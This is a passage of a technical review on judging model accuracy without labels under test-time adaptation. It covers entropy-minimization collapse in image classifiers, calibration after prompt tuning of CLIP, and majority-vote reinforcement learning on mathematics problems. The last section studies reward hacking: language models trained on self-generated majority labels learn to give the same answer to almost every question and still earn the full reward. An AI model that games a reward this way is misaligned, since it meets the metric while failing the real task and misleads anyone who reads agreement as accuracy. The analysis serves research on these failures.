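| Gaussian noise (1) | 13.7 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 6.6 |
| Shot noise (2) | 5.3 | 48.1 | 32.9 | 7.4 |
| Defocus blur (4) | 21.2 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Zoom blur (7) | 59.4 | 82.3 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Fog (10) | 82.1 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| JPEG compression (15) | 89.6 | 97.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

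The error of average confidence as an accuracy estimate first fell from 13.7 to 5.3 points, then rose to almost 90. Confidence probably started too low because of the temperature, then rose past the true accuracy. By the last corruption, the model classified less than 3% of the images correctly, but its mean confidence was around 90%.

Accuracy on clean images had the opposite pattern. As an estimate of accuracy on noisy images, it was far too high at first because clean images are much easier to classify. It became nearly exact at the end because the model could no longer classify clean images either. A small labeled set from the original data can therefore reveal a collapse, even though it gives a poor estimate of a working model's accuracy on noisy images.

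Lee and colleagues also found that the failing model put most images into a few classes. This resembles the collapse in Ding's model of shared parameters, where all questions end up with the same answer.

### Entropy minimization without a collapse

SAR also minimizes entropy, but average confidence under SAR had an error of only 5.2 points in both CIFAR10-C settings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the error for the last nine corruptions is the same to two decimal places in both settings, so the earlier corruptions apparently had no lasting effect on the model. This may be because SAR restores the original weights when average entropy gets very low.

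The CIFAR100-C results are a better counterexample. SAR did benefit from its earlier updates there, since resetting it at each new corruption lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points on average, but the error of average confidence still did not grow. The error also did not grow under Tent on ImageNet-C, where the model went through about five times as many updates as on the CIFAR benchmarks, at a quarter of the learning rate. Lee and colleagues call Tent's two continual CIFAR runs failures, but not the ImageNet-C run.

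Repeated entropy minimization therefore does not always make average confidence a worse estimate of accuracy. The large increases in estimation error occurred where the model collapsed. Confidence is also high in a collapsed model, so a user without labels can't tell from confidence alone whether the model has collapsed.

Lee and colleagues compared successful adaptation with failed adaptation but did not include an unadapted model as a baseline, so the comparison does not show how much the first updates changed calibration. They also did not measure how well confidence ranked right predictions above wrong ones within a batch, so the comparison covers only the level of confidence.

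### Why disagreement between successive versions failed

The disagreement estimator of Jiang and colleagues compares models from separate training runs. During adaptation there is usually only one model, so Lee and colleagues compared it with its previous version, counting the predictions that the latest update changed. One update changes very few predictions, so the estimated accuracy was almost always close to 100%. Under Tent on continual CIFAR100-C, the estimation error was 80.9 points. Even on working models, it was 40.1 points on single CIFAR100-C and 70.6 on single ImageNet-C.

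Lee and colleagues think the estimator failed because it requires independent models, and successive versions of one model are not independent. They tested this by using several independently pre-trained models instead, which reduced the estimator's error under Tent on continual CIFAR100-C from 80.9 to 14.5 points. They attribute the remaining error to poor calibration. Most of the original failure thus came from the choice of models to compare, and disagreement between independent models was still informative during the collapse. Perhaps these models continue to disagree because they collapse onto different classes.

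Adaptation can even make agreement more informative. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* studies an estimator that uses many models. Plotted on a suitable scale, the models' accuracies on the original and new data often lie on a line. When they do, the agreement between pairs of models tends to lie on the same line, so one can find the line without labels. One can then use it to convert a model's known accuracy on the original data into an estimate for the new data.

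On CIFAR10-C images with Gaussian noise, the unadapted models did not follow a line, and the accuracy estimates were off by 12.0 points. After adaptation with Tent, the models fit a line almost perfectly, and the error was 2.3 points. The proposed explanation is that adaptation simplifies the noise's effect on the models' internal features. The cosine similarity between a class's average features on clean and noisy images was 0.69 before adaptation and 0.99 after, so the noise then changed little more than the scale of the features.

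This result does not cover a collapse like the one on continual CIFAR100-C. For vision transformers, the experiments used only SAR because the other methods made these models collapse. The estimator also needs labeled original data and a set of models.

### How AETTA corrects for a collapse

AETTA needs only the adapted model and the unlabeled batch. It works in four steps:

1. Classify the batch normally, then ten more times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's internal outputs each time.
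2. Calculate the disagreement, which is the average share of images that a dropout run puts in a different class from the normal run.
3. Average the predicted probabilities over all dropout runs and all images in the batch, and calculate the entropy E of this average distribution.
4. Divide E by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of classes, and use the ratio to scale up the disagreement:

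estimated error = disagreement × (E / E_max)^(−3).

If dropout runs behaved like independent, jointly calibrated models, the disagreement from step 2 would equal the error without correction. A collapsed model doesn't meet this condition because it predicts the same few classes even when dropout switches off parts of it, so disagreement is low while the error is high.

In step 3, AETTA uses entropy to measure how evenly the whole batch is spread over the classes, whereas Tent minimizes the entropy of each prediction. Suppose a batch contains ten classes in equal numbers. A model that classifies every image correctly and with certainty has zero entropy on each image, but its average distribution is uniform, so the ratio is 1 and the correction leaves the disagreement unchanged. If a collapsed model divides the same images evenly between two classes, the ratio is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30, and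 the correction multiplies the disagreement by about 37. With a disagreement of 2%, the estimated accuracy falls from 98% to 27%. The true accuracy can't exceed 20%, because the model never predicts eight of the ten classes.

The theory supports only part of this formula. Lee and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities are too high by a constant factor for one favored class and too low by another constant factor for all the others. They prove that the error then equals a multiple of the disagreement, minus a second term. They drop the second term, which they lack the information to estimate, and choose the formula for the multiple because it worked in experiments. They examined different exponents on continual CIFAR100-C, one of the benchmarks in their main results, and used 3 everywhere.

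### Where the correction works and where it does not

Under Tent on continual CIFAR100-C, AETTA's accuracy estimates had an error of 5.9 points, compared with 58.3 for average confidence. AETTA's error was similar in the single setting, at 6.9 points. Some of this low error is easy to achieve, because any estimate near zero is nearly right once a model has collapsed. Estimating accuracy is harder while the model is declining, and AETTA's error was largest then, at 13.5 points on the fourth corruption.

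AETTA also estimated accuracy poorly after a partial failure. Under EATA on single CIFAR100-C, the model classified roughly 30% of the images correctly, and AETTA's estimate had an error of 20.2 points. The error was 8.2 points for a baseline that compares the adapted model with the original one on slightly altered images, and 10.7 points when accuracy on clean labeled images was used as the estimate.

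AETTA did even worse with a larger network, ResNet50, adapted by SoTTA on single ImageNet-C. Its error was 36.9 points, about twice the 17.9 points for average confidence. The number of classes may be part of the reason, since 64 images cannot cover 1,000 classes. Even if a model classified 64 images from 64 different classes correctly and with certainty, the ratio would be only 0.60, and the correction would multiply any disagreement by 4.6. AETTA would also treat correct predictions as a sign of collapse if most images in a batch really belonged to one class.

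### Using the estimates to reset a failing model

Lee and colleagues also used AETTA to decide when to restore a model's original weights. They reset the model when its last five estimated accuracies are lower than the five before, or when the estimate falls below 20%. The first condition depends only on changes over time, so it would still work if the estimates were always too high by the same amount. The second depends on the level of the estimate, and on some ImageNet-C corruptions it would reset a working model, because Tent's accuracy on them is below 20% even when the model hasn't failed.

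They tested the rule on continual CIFAR100-C. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never resetting.

| When the model resets | Tent | EATA | SAR | Average of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AETTA's estimate falls | +36.8 | +48.6 | −5.7 | +11.7 |
| The corruption changes | +38.9 | +22.2 | −3.3 | +8.7 |
| After every batch | +33.6 | +51.3 | −7.0 | +5.1 |
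| Average entropy gets very low | +24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.7 |

AETTA's reset rule did better on average than resetting whenever the corruption changes, even though the latter requires information that a real user would not have. Nearly all the benefit came from Tent and EATA, the two methods that collapsed. For SAR and two other methods that had been working, the resets lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points because they discarded useful updates.

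The rule in the last row of the table uses entropy, the quantity being minimized, as the warning sign. With Tent, this rule had no effect until the eighth corruption, when accuracy had already fallen below 20%. With EATA, it never had an effect, even though the model collapsed.

### Later work with labeled original data

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) replaces the accuracy estimate with an alarm that goes off when the average error since the start of adaptation exceeds the original model's error on the original data by more than a fixed tolerance. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 20%.

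Their method flags predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. Like ATC, it sets the threshold on labeled original data, in this case 1,000 images, but it does so again after every update. They consider this essential because Tent raises confidence over time, so that an old threshold would flag too few errors. The error on the new images is then at least

share of new images flagged − share of labeled images flagged although the original model classified them correctly.

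If the method flags 45% of the new images and wrongly flags 5% of the labeled ones, the classifier's error on the new images is at least 40%. This bound holds as long as the share of new images wrongly flagged is no larger than the share of labeled images wrongly flagged plus the share of new images whose errors the method missed. Confidence doesn't need to be calibrated, but it must separate right predictions from wrong ones well enough to meet this condition. Checking the condition requires labels for the new images, but it held in nearly all of the experiments.

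With the most severe noise on ImageNet-C, the alarm went off within 25 batches for all four adaptation methods tested, including Tent and SAR. It did not go off on uncorrupted images. When the model's uncertainty was used directly as an estimate of its error, it did not reveal the rise in error in most comparisons.

Schirmer and colleagues also deliberately made Tent collapse by using a very high learning rate, until the model put every image in the same class. The alarm went off soon afterwards, probably because of the labeled data more than any information left in the confidence values. A collapsed model gets nearly all the labeled images wrong, so the best threshold flags almost everything.

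The confidence-based alarm failed for two adaptation techniques that change only the classifier's last layer. Both rescale that layer at every step, which makes confidence nearly the same for all images at the start of adaptation, so no threshold separates right predictions from wrong ones well. Schirmer and colleagues made the alarm work again by replacing confidence with the distance between an image's internal features and the nearest class prototype, a vector that represents a typical member of the class.

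## Prompt tuning of image-text models: accuracy rises while calibration worsens

With Tent, average confidence became useless as an accuracy estimate mainly when the classifier collapsed. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022, also minimizes entropy, but it starts over for each image, so errors cannot build up. It raises accuracy a little on average but pushes confidence well above accuracy.

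### How CLIP classifies an image and what TPT changes

TPT works on image-text models such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector. Its training made the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". If s_k is the cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector of class k, the probability of class k is

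p_k = exp(s_k / 0.01) / Σ_j exp(s_j / 0.01).

Dividing by 0.01 makes the probabilities very sensitive to small changes in the similarities. If two classes have similarities of 0.26 and 0.25, the first class has a probability of 73%. If adjusting the prompt changes the similarities to 0.27 and 0.24, that probability rises to 95%, although the predicted class is the same.

TPT adjusts the vectors that represent the words "a photo of a" and leaves both networks fixed. For each test image, it does the following:

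1. Create 63 randomly altered copies of the image, which makes 64 views with the original.
2. Classify all the views and select the 10% with the lowest entropy.
3. Average the probabilities over the selected views and calculate the entropy of this average.
4. Change the prompt by one gradient step that lowers this entropy.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt.

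If p̄_k is the average probability of class k over the selected views, the quantity to minimize is

L = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) minimizes the entropy of the average prediction across selected augmented views of an image. This entropy is low only when the selected views all receive confident predictions of the same class. TPT therefore rewards consistency between views as well as confidence, which may be why it improves accuracy.

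### Accuracy and calibration after tuning

*C-TPT* (Yoon et al., 2024) found that TPT makes CLIP's calibration worse. Across 11 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of pet, texture and satellite images, TPT raised the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 63.7% to 65.0%, but it also raised average ECE from 4.4 to 11.6 percentage points. With the older ResNet-50 network, ECE rose from 5.6 to 11.7.

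Two later groups repeated the ViT-B/16 comparison and got almost the same result. Average ECE rose from 4.3 to 11.4 in *D-TPT* (Han and Hwang, 2025) and from 4.3 to 11.3 in *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Accuracy rose by a little over one point in both.

In *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that taking two entropy steps per image instead of one raised average ECE on ten of the datasets from 11.7 to 18.9, while accuracy barely changed, from 64.6% to 64.7%. The starting prompt also matters. When Han and Hwang started from a prompt learned from labeled images, TPT raised ECE from 5.2 to 18.6 but improved accuracy by less than one point.

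Results on DTD, a texture dataset with 47 classes, illustrate how prompt tuning can affect mean confidence as an estimate of accuracy. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. Yoon and colleagues measured an accuracy of 44.3% and an ECE of 8.5 for the untuned model, so its mean confidence was between 35.8% and 52.8%. After tuning, accuracy was 46.7% and ECE was 21.2, so mean confidence was at most 67.9%.

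*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after entropy minimization on DTD, the model's mean confidence in its wrong answers was 60.9%. If its right answers received at least as much confidence, average confidence would overestimate accuracy by at least about 14 to 21 points, compared with at most 8.5 before tuning. This lower limit is approximate because it combines figures from separate experiments.

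### Why confidence rises on wrong answers too

Han and Hwang explain the overconfidence geometrically. CLIP scales all vectors to length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Lowering entropy moves the text vector closest to the image even closer and pushes the others away. This widens the range of similarities, as in the two-class example, and the top class gains probability whether or not it is right.

Choi and colleagues found that entropy minimization lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones. Because the two drops are almost equal, they distort the level of confidence much more than how it ranks the answers.

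Liang and colleagues tested whether inflated confidence is the main problem by keeping TPT's answers but pairing each with CLIP's confidence on that image before tuning. ECE fell substantially, to below that of C-TPT, a method designed to improve calibration. Most of the calibration error therefore came from the change in confidence, not the change in answers.

### Spreading the class vectors apart

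The usual repairs keep entropy minimization and add a second term to the objective. The idea comes from a comparison of 80 hand-written prompts by Yoon and colleagues. Prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in calibration, and ECE was lower when the text vectors of the classes were farther apart. The correlation averaged −0.76 for ViT-B/16. TPT tends to draw these vectors together, so several methods push them apart again:

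- **C-TPT** maximizes the average distance between the class vectors and their mean.
- **O-TPT**, from Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, pushes the class vectors toward right angles with one another.
- **A-TPT**, from Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, maximizes the angle between each class vector and its nearest neighbor. This avoids a limitation of O-TPT, since 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot all be at right angles in CLIP's 512 dimensions.

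D-TPT, the method of Han and Hwang, instead spreads each class vector's values more evenly across its dimensions, because a single dimension otherwise dominates. It lowers ECE even though the class vectors end up about as close together as under TPT, so calibration can improve without moving the classes further apart.

These terms need no labels because they depend only on the prompt and the class names. Jang and colleagues point out that the gradient of the corrective term is therefore identical for every image, since every image starts from the same prompt and gets only one step. This means the gradient contains no information about which images the model gets wrong.

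It is still unclear why the terms help. Jang and colleagues prove that spreading the class vectors apart lowers the expected entropy for image vectors in random directions, up to a small error term, so it should, if anything, raise confidence. They argue that the combined objective leads to prompts where the loss changes little under small perturbations, and they find lower ECE for such prompts. In support, they took the entropy step and the O-TPT step one after the other instead of together, and ECE stayed near 12, compared with 4.5 for the combined step.

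Another possible explanation for this experiment's result is that the corrections work partly by undoing the tuning. The optimizer, AdamW, makes a first step of nearly the same size however large the gradient is, so a strong corrective term reduces the share of a combined step that goes to entropy minimization.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. When Liang and colleagues reran the methods, TPT gained 1.2 points over untuned CLIP, C-TPT 0.6, A-TPT 0.2 and O-TPT 0.1. A-TPT's calibration was also worse than Ahamed and colleagues had reported. Its average ECE was 4.3, the same as untuned CLIP's, rather than below 3.

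A correction of fixed strength can also be too weak for one dataset and too strong for another. Jang and colleagues found that O-TPT remained overconfident on textures and satellite images but became underconfident on SUN397, a dataset of scene images.

### What happens to the ranking

Before tuning, CLIP's uncertainty separates its correct answers from its wrong ones fairly well. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.79 on DTD and 0.89 on pets, using entropy as the measure of uncertainty.

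Han and Hwang measured ranking before and after tuning with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% of predictions. Suppose a model gets three of four answers right. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates among the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the AURC is 0.52. Lower is better, but AURC also improves when accuracy rises, so it has to be read together with accuracy.

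The table gives averages over the 11 datasets. AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | ECE | AURC | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 63.8 | 4.3 | 184.3 | 56.1 | 5.3 | 254.2 |
| TPT | 65.1 | 11.4 | 185.6 | 58.1 | 11.3 | 251.2 |
| C-TPT | 64.5 | 5.0 | 187.5 | 57.6 | 6.2 | 243.9 |
| O-TPT | 64.0 | 4.8 | 187.3 | 57.4 | 5.6 | 245.0 |
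| D-TPT | 64.7 | 4.2 | 181.7 | 57.1 | 5.9 | 245.3 |

For ViT-B/16, TPT nearly tripled the ECE but changed AURC by less than 1%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, AURC would be around 349 (the error rate times 1,000), so the tuned model's confidence still ranks its answers well. The ranking probably got slightly worse, because AURC should have fallen when accuracy rose.

On individual datasets, the level of confidence and how well it ranks answers can change separately. On DTD, ECE rose from 8.1 to 21.3, while AURC hardly changed, from 313 to 315. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, accuracy rose and ECE fell from 5.0 to 4.5, yet AURC worsened from 12.4 to 14.8. Someone who looked only at ECE would wrongly conclude that tuning had made confidence on Caltech101 more useful for picking out errors.

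On ViT-B/16, C-TPT and O-TPT removed more than half of TPT's calibration error, but their AURC was slightly higher than TPT's, so they mainly offset the excess confidence. On ResNet-50, they improved the ranking of predictions by confidence, since AURC fell even though accuracy was lower than under TPT. About four-fifths of C-TPT's improvement came from two datasets, satellite images and flowers.

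D-TPT had the best AURC on ViT-B/16, but this depended on the starting prompt. With the prompt learned from labeled images, it reduced ECE from 18.6 to 7.0, while AURC rose from 191 to 195.

### Rescaling confidence or replacing the objective

If the ranking is mostly intact, rescaling should correct much of the miscalibration. Yoon and colleagues fitted a single temperature to TPT's outputs on labeled ImageNet images and applied it to the other datasets. This reduced ECE, though usually less than C-TPT did.

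Liang and colleagues calibrate the tuned model without labels by using the untuned model as the reference. For each image, their method, CoTS, takes the most confident altered views and finds the temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence on them closest to the untuned model's. It then applies this temperature to the prediction for the original image. CoTS lowered average ECE from 11.3 to 4.3 without changing accuracy.

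CoTS keeps confidence near its level before tuning, so average confidence cannot reflect any accuracy that tuning adds. This matters little when the gain is one or two points. The method also depends on the untuned model being well calibrated on the new data. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are especially hard to classify, untuned CLIP with ResNet-50 already had an ECE of 21.2. TPT raised it to 31.0, and CoTS only lowered it to 17.5.

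Choi and colleagues replace entropy minimization with an objective that pulls the prediction for the original image toward the average prediction over the altered views. That average stays spread out when the views disagree. The new objective also acts directly on the prediction the user receives. Under standard entropy minimization, the class favored by the altered views differed from the final answer on 20.9% of images, compared with 4.2% under the new objective.

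On ten datasets with ViT-B/16 and the starting prompt "a photo of a", they report an average ECE of 3.65, compared with 11.67 for TPT, 5.32 for C-TPT and 4.46 for O-TPT. The TPT and C-TPT figures match those of Yoon and colleagues when ImageNet is excluded, so these results are not another replication. Accuracy was 65.7%, about one point higher than with TPT.

The new objective also lowered entropy by about 0.25 for right answers but raised it by about 0.14 for wrong ones. On DTD, mean confidence was 73.1% for right answers and 35.5% for wrong ones. Since accuracy was 47.1%, overall mean confidence was about 53%, or 6 points too high. The opposite changes in entropy suggest that the ranking of answers by confidence improved as well as the overall level of confidence, although a difference between averages is weaker evidence than AURC or AUROC would be.

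## Majority-vote reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

Majority-vote reinforcement learning keeps every update, whereas prompt tuning starts over for each image. In the worked example, this training raised agreement to 1 and improved the accuracy of single answers to that of the initial majority vote, but no higher. Agreement also rose in real models trained on mathematics problems, but some ended well above the accuracy of their initial majority vote, while others ended below it and came to give the same answer to nearly every question.

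### Two versions of one algorithm

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without using its answers. For each question, they took the majority answer among 64 rollouts as the pseudo-label. They updated the model on 32 of these rollouts, rewarding each with 1 if its answer matched the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The updated model produced the votes the next time the question came up. They trained separately on each benchmark and tested the model on the same questions. They made 10 passes over the 500 questions of MATH-500 and 80 passes over the much smaller AIME 2024.

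Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed nearly the same algorithm at about the same time in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and called it Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). It uses the same 32 rollouts for both the vote and the update, and processes 16 questions per step. The more important difference is that they mostly trained on large collections of problems and tested on other problems, which shows whether the model has become better at mathematics in general.

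### Gains beyond the initial majority vote

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, the model improved about as much as one trained on the same questions with the true answers. Training on one mathematics benchmark also improved accuracy on the others. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

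Other groups have reproduced the gains. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, ran TTRL on several Qwen and Llama models. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 31.7% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 39.5% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, made the broadest comparison and found an average gain of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

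Zuo and colleagues also found that single answers can become more accurate than the initial majority vote. After they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems from the AMC competitions, its single-answer accuracy was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers before training. They explain that the votes improve along with the model. For this to happen, training must change some majority answers from wrong to right, so majority stability cannot have held for every question.

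Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest questions with an average of 624 tokens. The untrained model may often have reached the token limit or failed to state a final answer clearly. Learning to finish its solutions would raise both accuracy and agreement, so the higher agreement would reflect a real improvement.

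Zuo and colleagues also explain how a model can learn from pseudo-labels that are mostly wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's most frequent answer had only 16.6% of the votes, so most wrong rollouts disagreed with the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0.

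This protection depends on low agreement. If the most common answer is wrong and has a share m of the votes, and the right answer has a share c, then a share m + c of the rollouts get the wrong reward. With m = 0.15 and c = 0.05, this is 20% of the rollouts. Once training has raised m to 1, every rollout on that question gets the wrong reward.

### Collapse on a large training set

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 AIME problems from before 2024, and DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the model was trained on the MATH or older AIME problems, majority-vote rewards (SRT) led to about the same peak accuracy as correctness rewards. With each of the three collections, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's accuracy.

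On DAPO, accuracy under SRT at first rose as quickly as with correctness rewards, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with correctness rewards kept improving. When accuracy fell, agreement and divergence from the original model suddenly jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on the MATH problems for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

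When accuracy on DAPO peaked, the model had processed only 6,400 to 9,600 questions (16 per step), about half of the collection, so it had probably not trained on any question more than once. The formula for a single question cannot explain this collapse, because it describes repeated updates on the same question. The model must have learned something that raised agreement on questions it had not yet trained on.

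### Why ignoring the question earns the full reward

The reward depends only on whether an answer matches the majority answer to the same question. If a model answers 7 to every question, the majority answer is always 7, and every rollout receives the maximum reward of 1. A model that works through each problem and gives the majority answer in 60% of its rollouts has an average reward of only 0.6, even if all its majority answers are right.

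A model can also earn the full reward by settling on one answer per question, right or wrong. But on a new question, it has to reach that answer consistently, which is difficult if the problem is hard. Giving the same answer to every question is easier and earns the full reward on new questions too. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why the model collapsed sooner on the harder DAPO problems than on MATH.

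The collapsed state also tends to last. The update compares each reward with the average for the same question, so when all rewards are 1, none is above average and the reward stops changing the model. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model still pulls it back, and Shafayat and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of just 0.001.

In another experiment, the original model's majority answers served as pseudo-labels and stayed fixed throughout training. A model that answers 7 to every question then earns a reward only on questions whose pseudo-label is 7. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's. The collapse therefore depends on the model producing new labels as it changes, not only on some labels being wrong.

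This collapse is about the worst possible case for estimating accuracy from agreement. If the model gives the same answer to every question, agreement is 1 on all of them, including new ones, while accuracy is close to zero. Agreement then overestimates accuracy by almost 100 percentage points and has an AUROC of 0.5.

### The same pattern under other settings

He et al. repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same DAPO problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or exceeded training with correctness rewards on three competition benchmarks. Later, benchmark accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward matched the correctness reward, also fell.

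He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Some settings delayed the decline, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data. The timing of the collapse differs between models, and they use it to predict how much a model would gain from correctness rewards.

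Entropy fell faster under majority-vote training than under correctness rewards, although the reward does not include entropy. A user who checked entropy instead of agreement in these runs would also have seen the model become more certain as it got worse. In the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues, however, the text before the final answer had very high entropy. Majority-vote training thus has no fixed effect on token-level entropy, so entropy is hard to interpret without knowing how the model has failed.

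### Small training sets do not collapse

He and colleagues then trained on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 questions. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Accuracy remained stable with 32 or 128 questions, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 questions and always collapsed with 512.

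The model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest, so repetition alone does not cause the collapse. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half its value with 512 questions. He and colleagues think that training on a small set changes the model's behavior on those questions but leaves its general abilities mostly intact.

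Shafayat and colleagues give a related explanation for their run on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. The model soon settled on one answer to each question. All rollouts then received the same reward, and training had almost no further effect. In a large collection, the model keeps encountering new questions on which its rollouts give different answers, so training continues to favor any behavior that raises agreement.

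These results suggest that majority-vote training is fairly safe on a typical benchmark, which is where Zuo and colleagues used it. Work by He and colleagues confirmed this with 40 AMC problems, on which agreement and accuracy both rose and then stabilized.

### What agreement indicates about the training questions

Agreement can be a poor estimate of accuracy even when training is stable. He et al. tested an extreme case by selecting 32 DAPO questions on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. They trained on these questions in the usual way. In a few early steps, one or two of the pseudo-labels were right by chance, because the training votes used only eight rollouts. After 100 steps, none were right, and agreement was converging.

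The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. So training on wrong answers can improve a model's accuracy on other questions, which is a strong point in the method's favor. The model may benefit from practice at finishing its solutions, or from still learning to avoid many other wrong answers, but the experiment does not separate these explanations. The table compares this run with three others by He and colleagues.

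| Training questions | Agreement | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random DAPO questions | Rose to nearly 1 | Stayed high | Stable |
| 32 DAPO questions with wrong majorities | Converged upward | Majority answers all wrong after 100 steps | Rose |
| 40 AMC questions | Rose, then stabilized | Rose, then stabilized | Rose |
| About 17,000 DAPO questions | Kept rising | Rose, then fell | Rose, then fell |

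Agreement increased in all four runs, so a user cannot tell from an increase which of the runs theirs resembles. The first two runs had the same number of questions and the same training settings. They differed only in their initial majorities, which determined whether high agreement at the end came with high accuracy or zero accuracy. He and colleagues chose the wrong majorities on purpose. An ordinary benchmark would contain a mixture of right and wrong majorities, and a user without labels would not know the proportions.

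Results on AIME 2024 give an idea of the size of the error on a real benchmark. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an agreement of 0.166 and a single-answer accuracy of 12.9%, so agreement overestimated accuracy by less than 4 points. The majority answer was right on 37% of the questions, about 20 points above agreement. After Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on these questions, its answers to almost every question were nearly unanimous. In the TTRL run, the final accuracy was 40.2%, and the majority answer was rarely right on more than half of the questions during training.

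If both runs ended with similar accuracy, agreement overestimated the accuracy of a single answer by nearly 60 points and that of the majority answer by about 50. These figures are rough because they combine two studies and the initial votes used a different sampling temperature from the accuracy test. Still, the model's accuracy roughly tripled, and agreement became a much worse estimate of it.

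### Which questions improve and which get worse

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared each question's share of correct answers at the first three checkpoints of TTRL with its share at the last five. They classed a question as learned if the share rose from below 0.15 to at least 0.5, degraded if it started at 0.5 or more and fell by over 0.2, and marginally degraded if it started between 0.15 and 0.7 and fell by over 0.15.

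Across three models and two benchmarks, the models answered 44.5% of the questions correctly throughout training, learned to answer 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly makes a model more consistent on questions it could already solve. The table converts their percentages for MATH-500 into numbers of questions for two of the models.

| Change during training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
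|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 14 | 315 |
| Learned | 1 | 3 |
| Degraded, including marginally | 301 | 79 |
| Wrong throughout | 182 | 101 |
| Intermediate, without a notable fall | 2 | 2 |

The third model, Qwen3-4B, answered 372 questions correctly throughout, learned to answer two, and clearly degraded on four. The damage therefore depends strongly on the model. It was greatest where the model could solve many questions but not reliably. On AIME 2025, almost nothing degraded for the Llama model because it could solve almost none of the questions to begin with.

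These counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracy reported for the same runs. Lin and colleagues report that the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. But more than half of the benchmark's questions were clearly degraded for this model, and these lost an average of 0.63 in accuracy. Even if each of them had started at an accuracy of 1, and all others had ended as high as their category and average change allow, final accuracy could be at most about 31%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives at most 72%, compared with a reported 81.0%.

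Lin and colleagues say that gains on questions the model could already solve hide the losses, but the Llama model had only 14 such questions, and its average accuracy on them fell slightly. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints or different ways of sampling answers. Zuo and colleagues reported a higher final accuracy for this model, 61.6%, so Lin and colleagues' run may have been unusually poor. It seems safe to conclude that the model got worse on more questions than it learned to solve, but not that 301 of 500 is typical.

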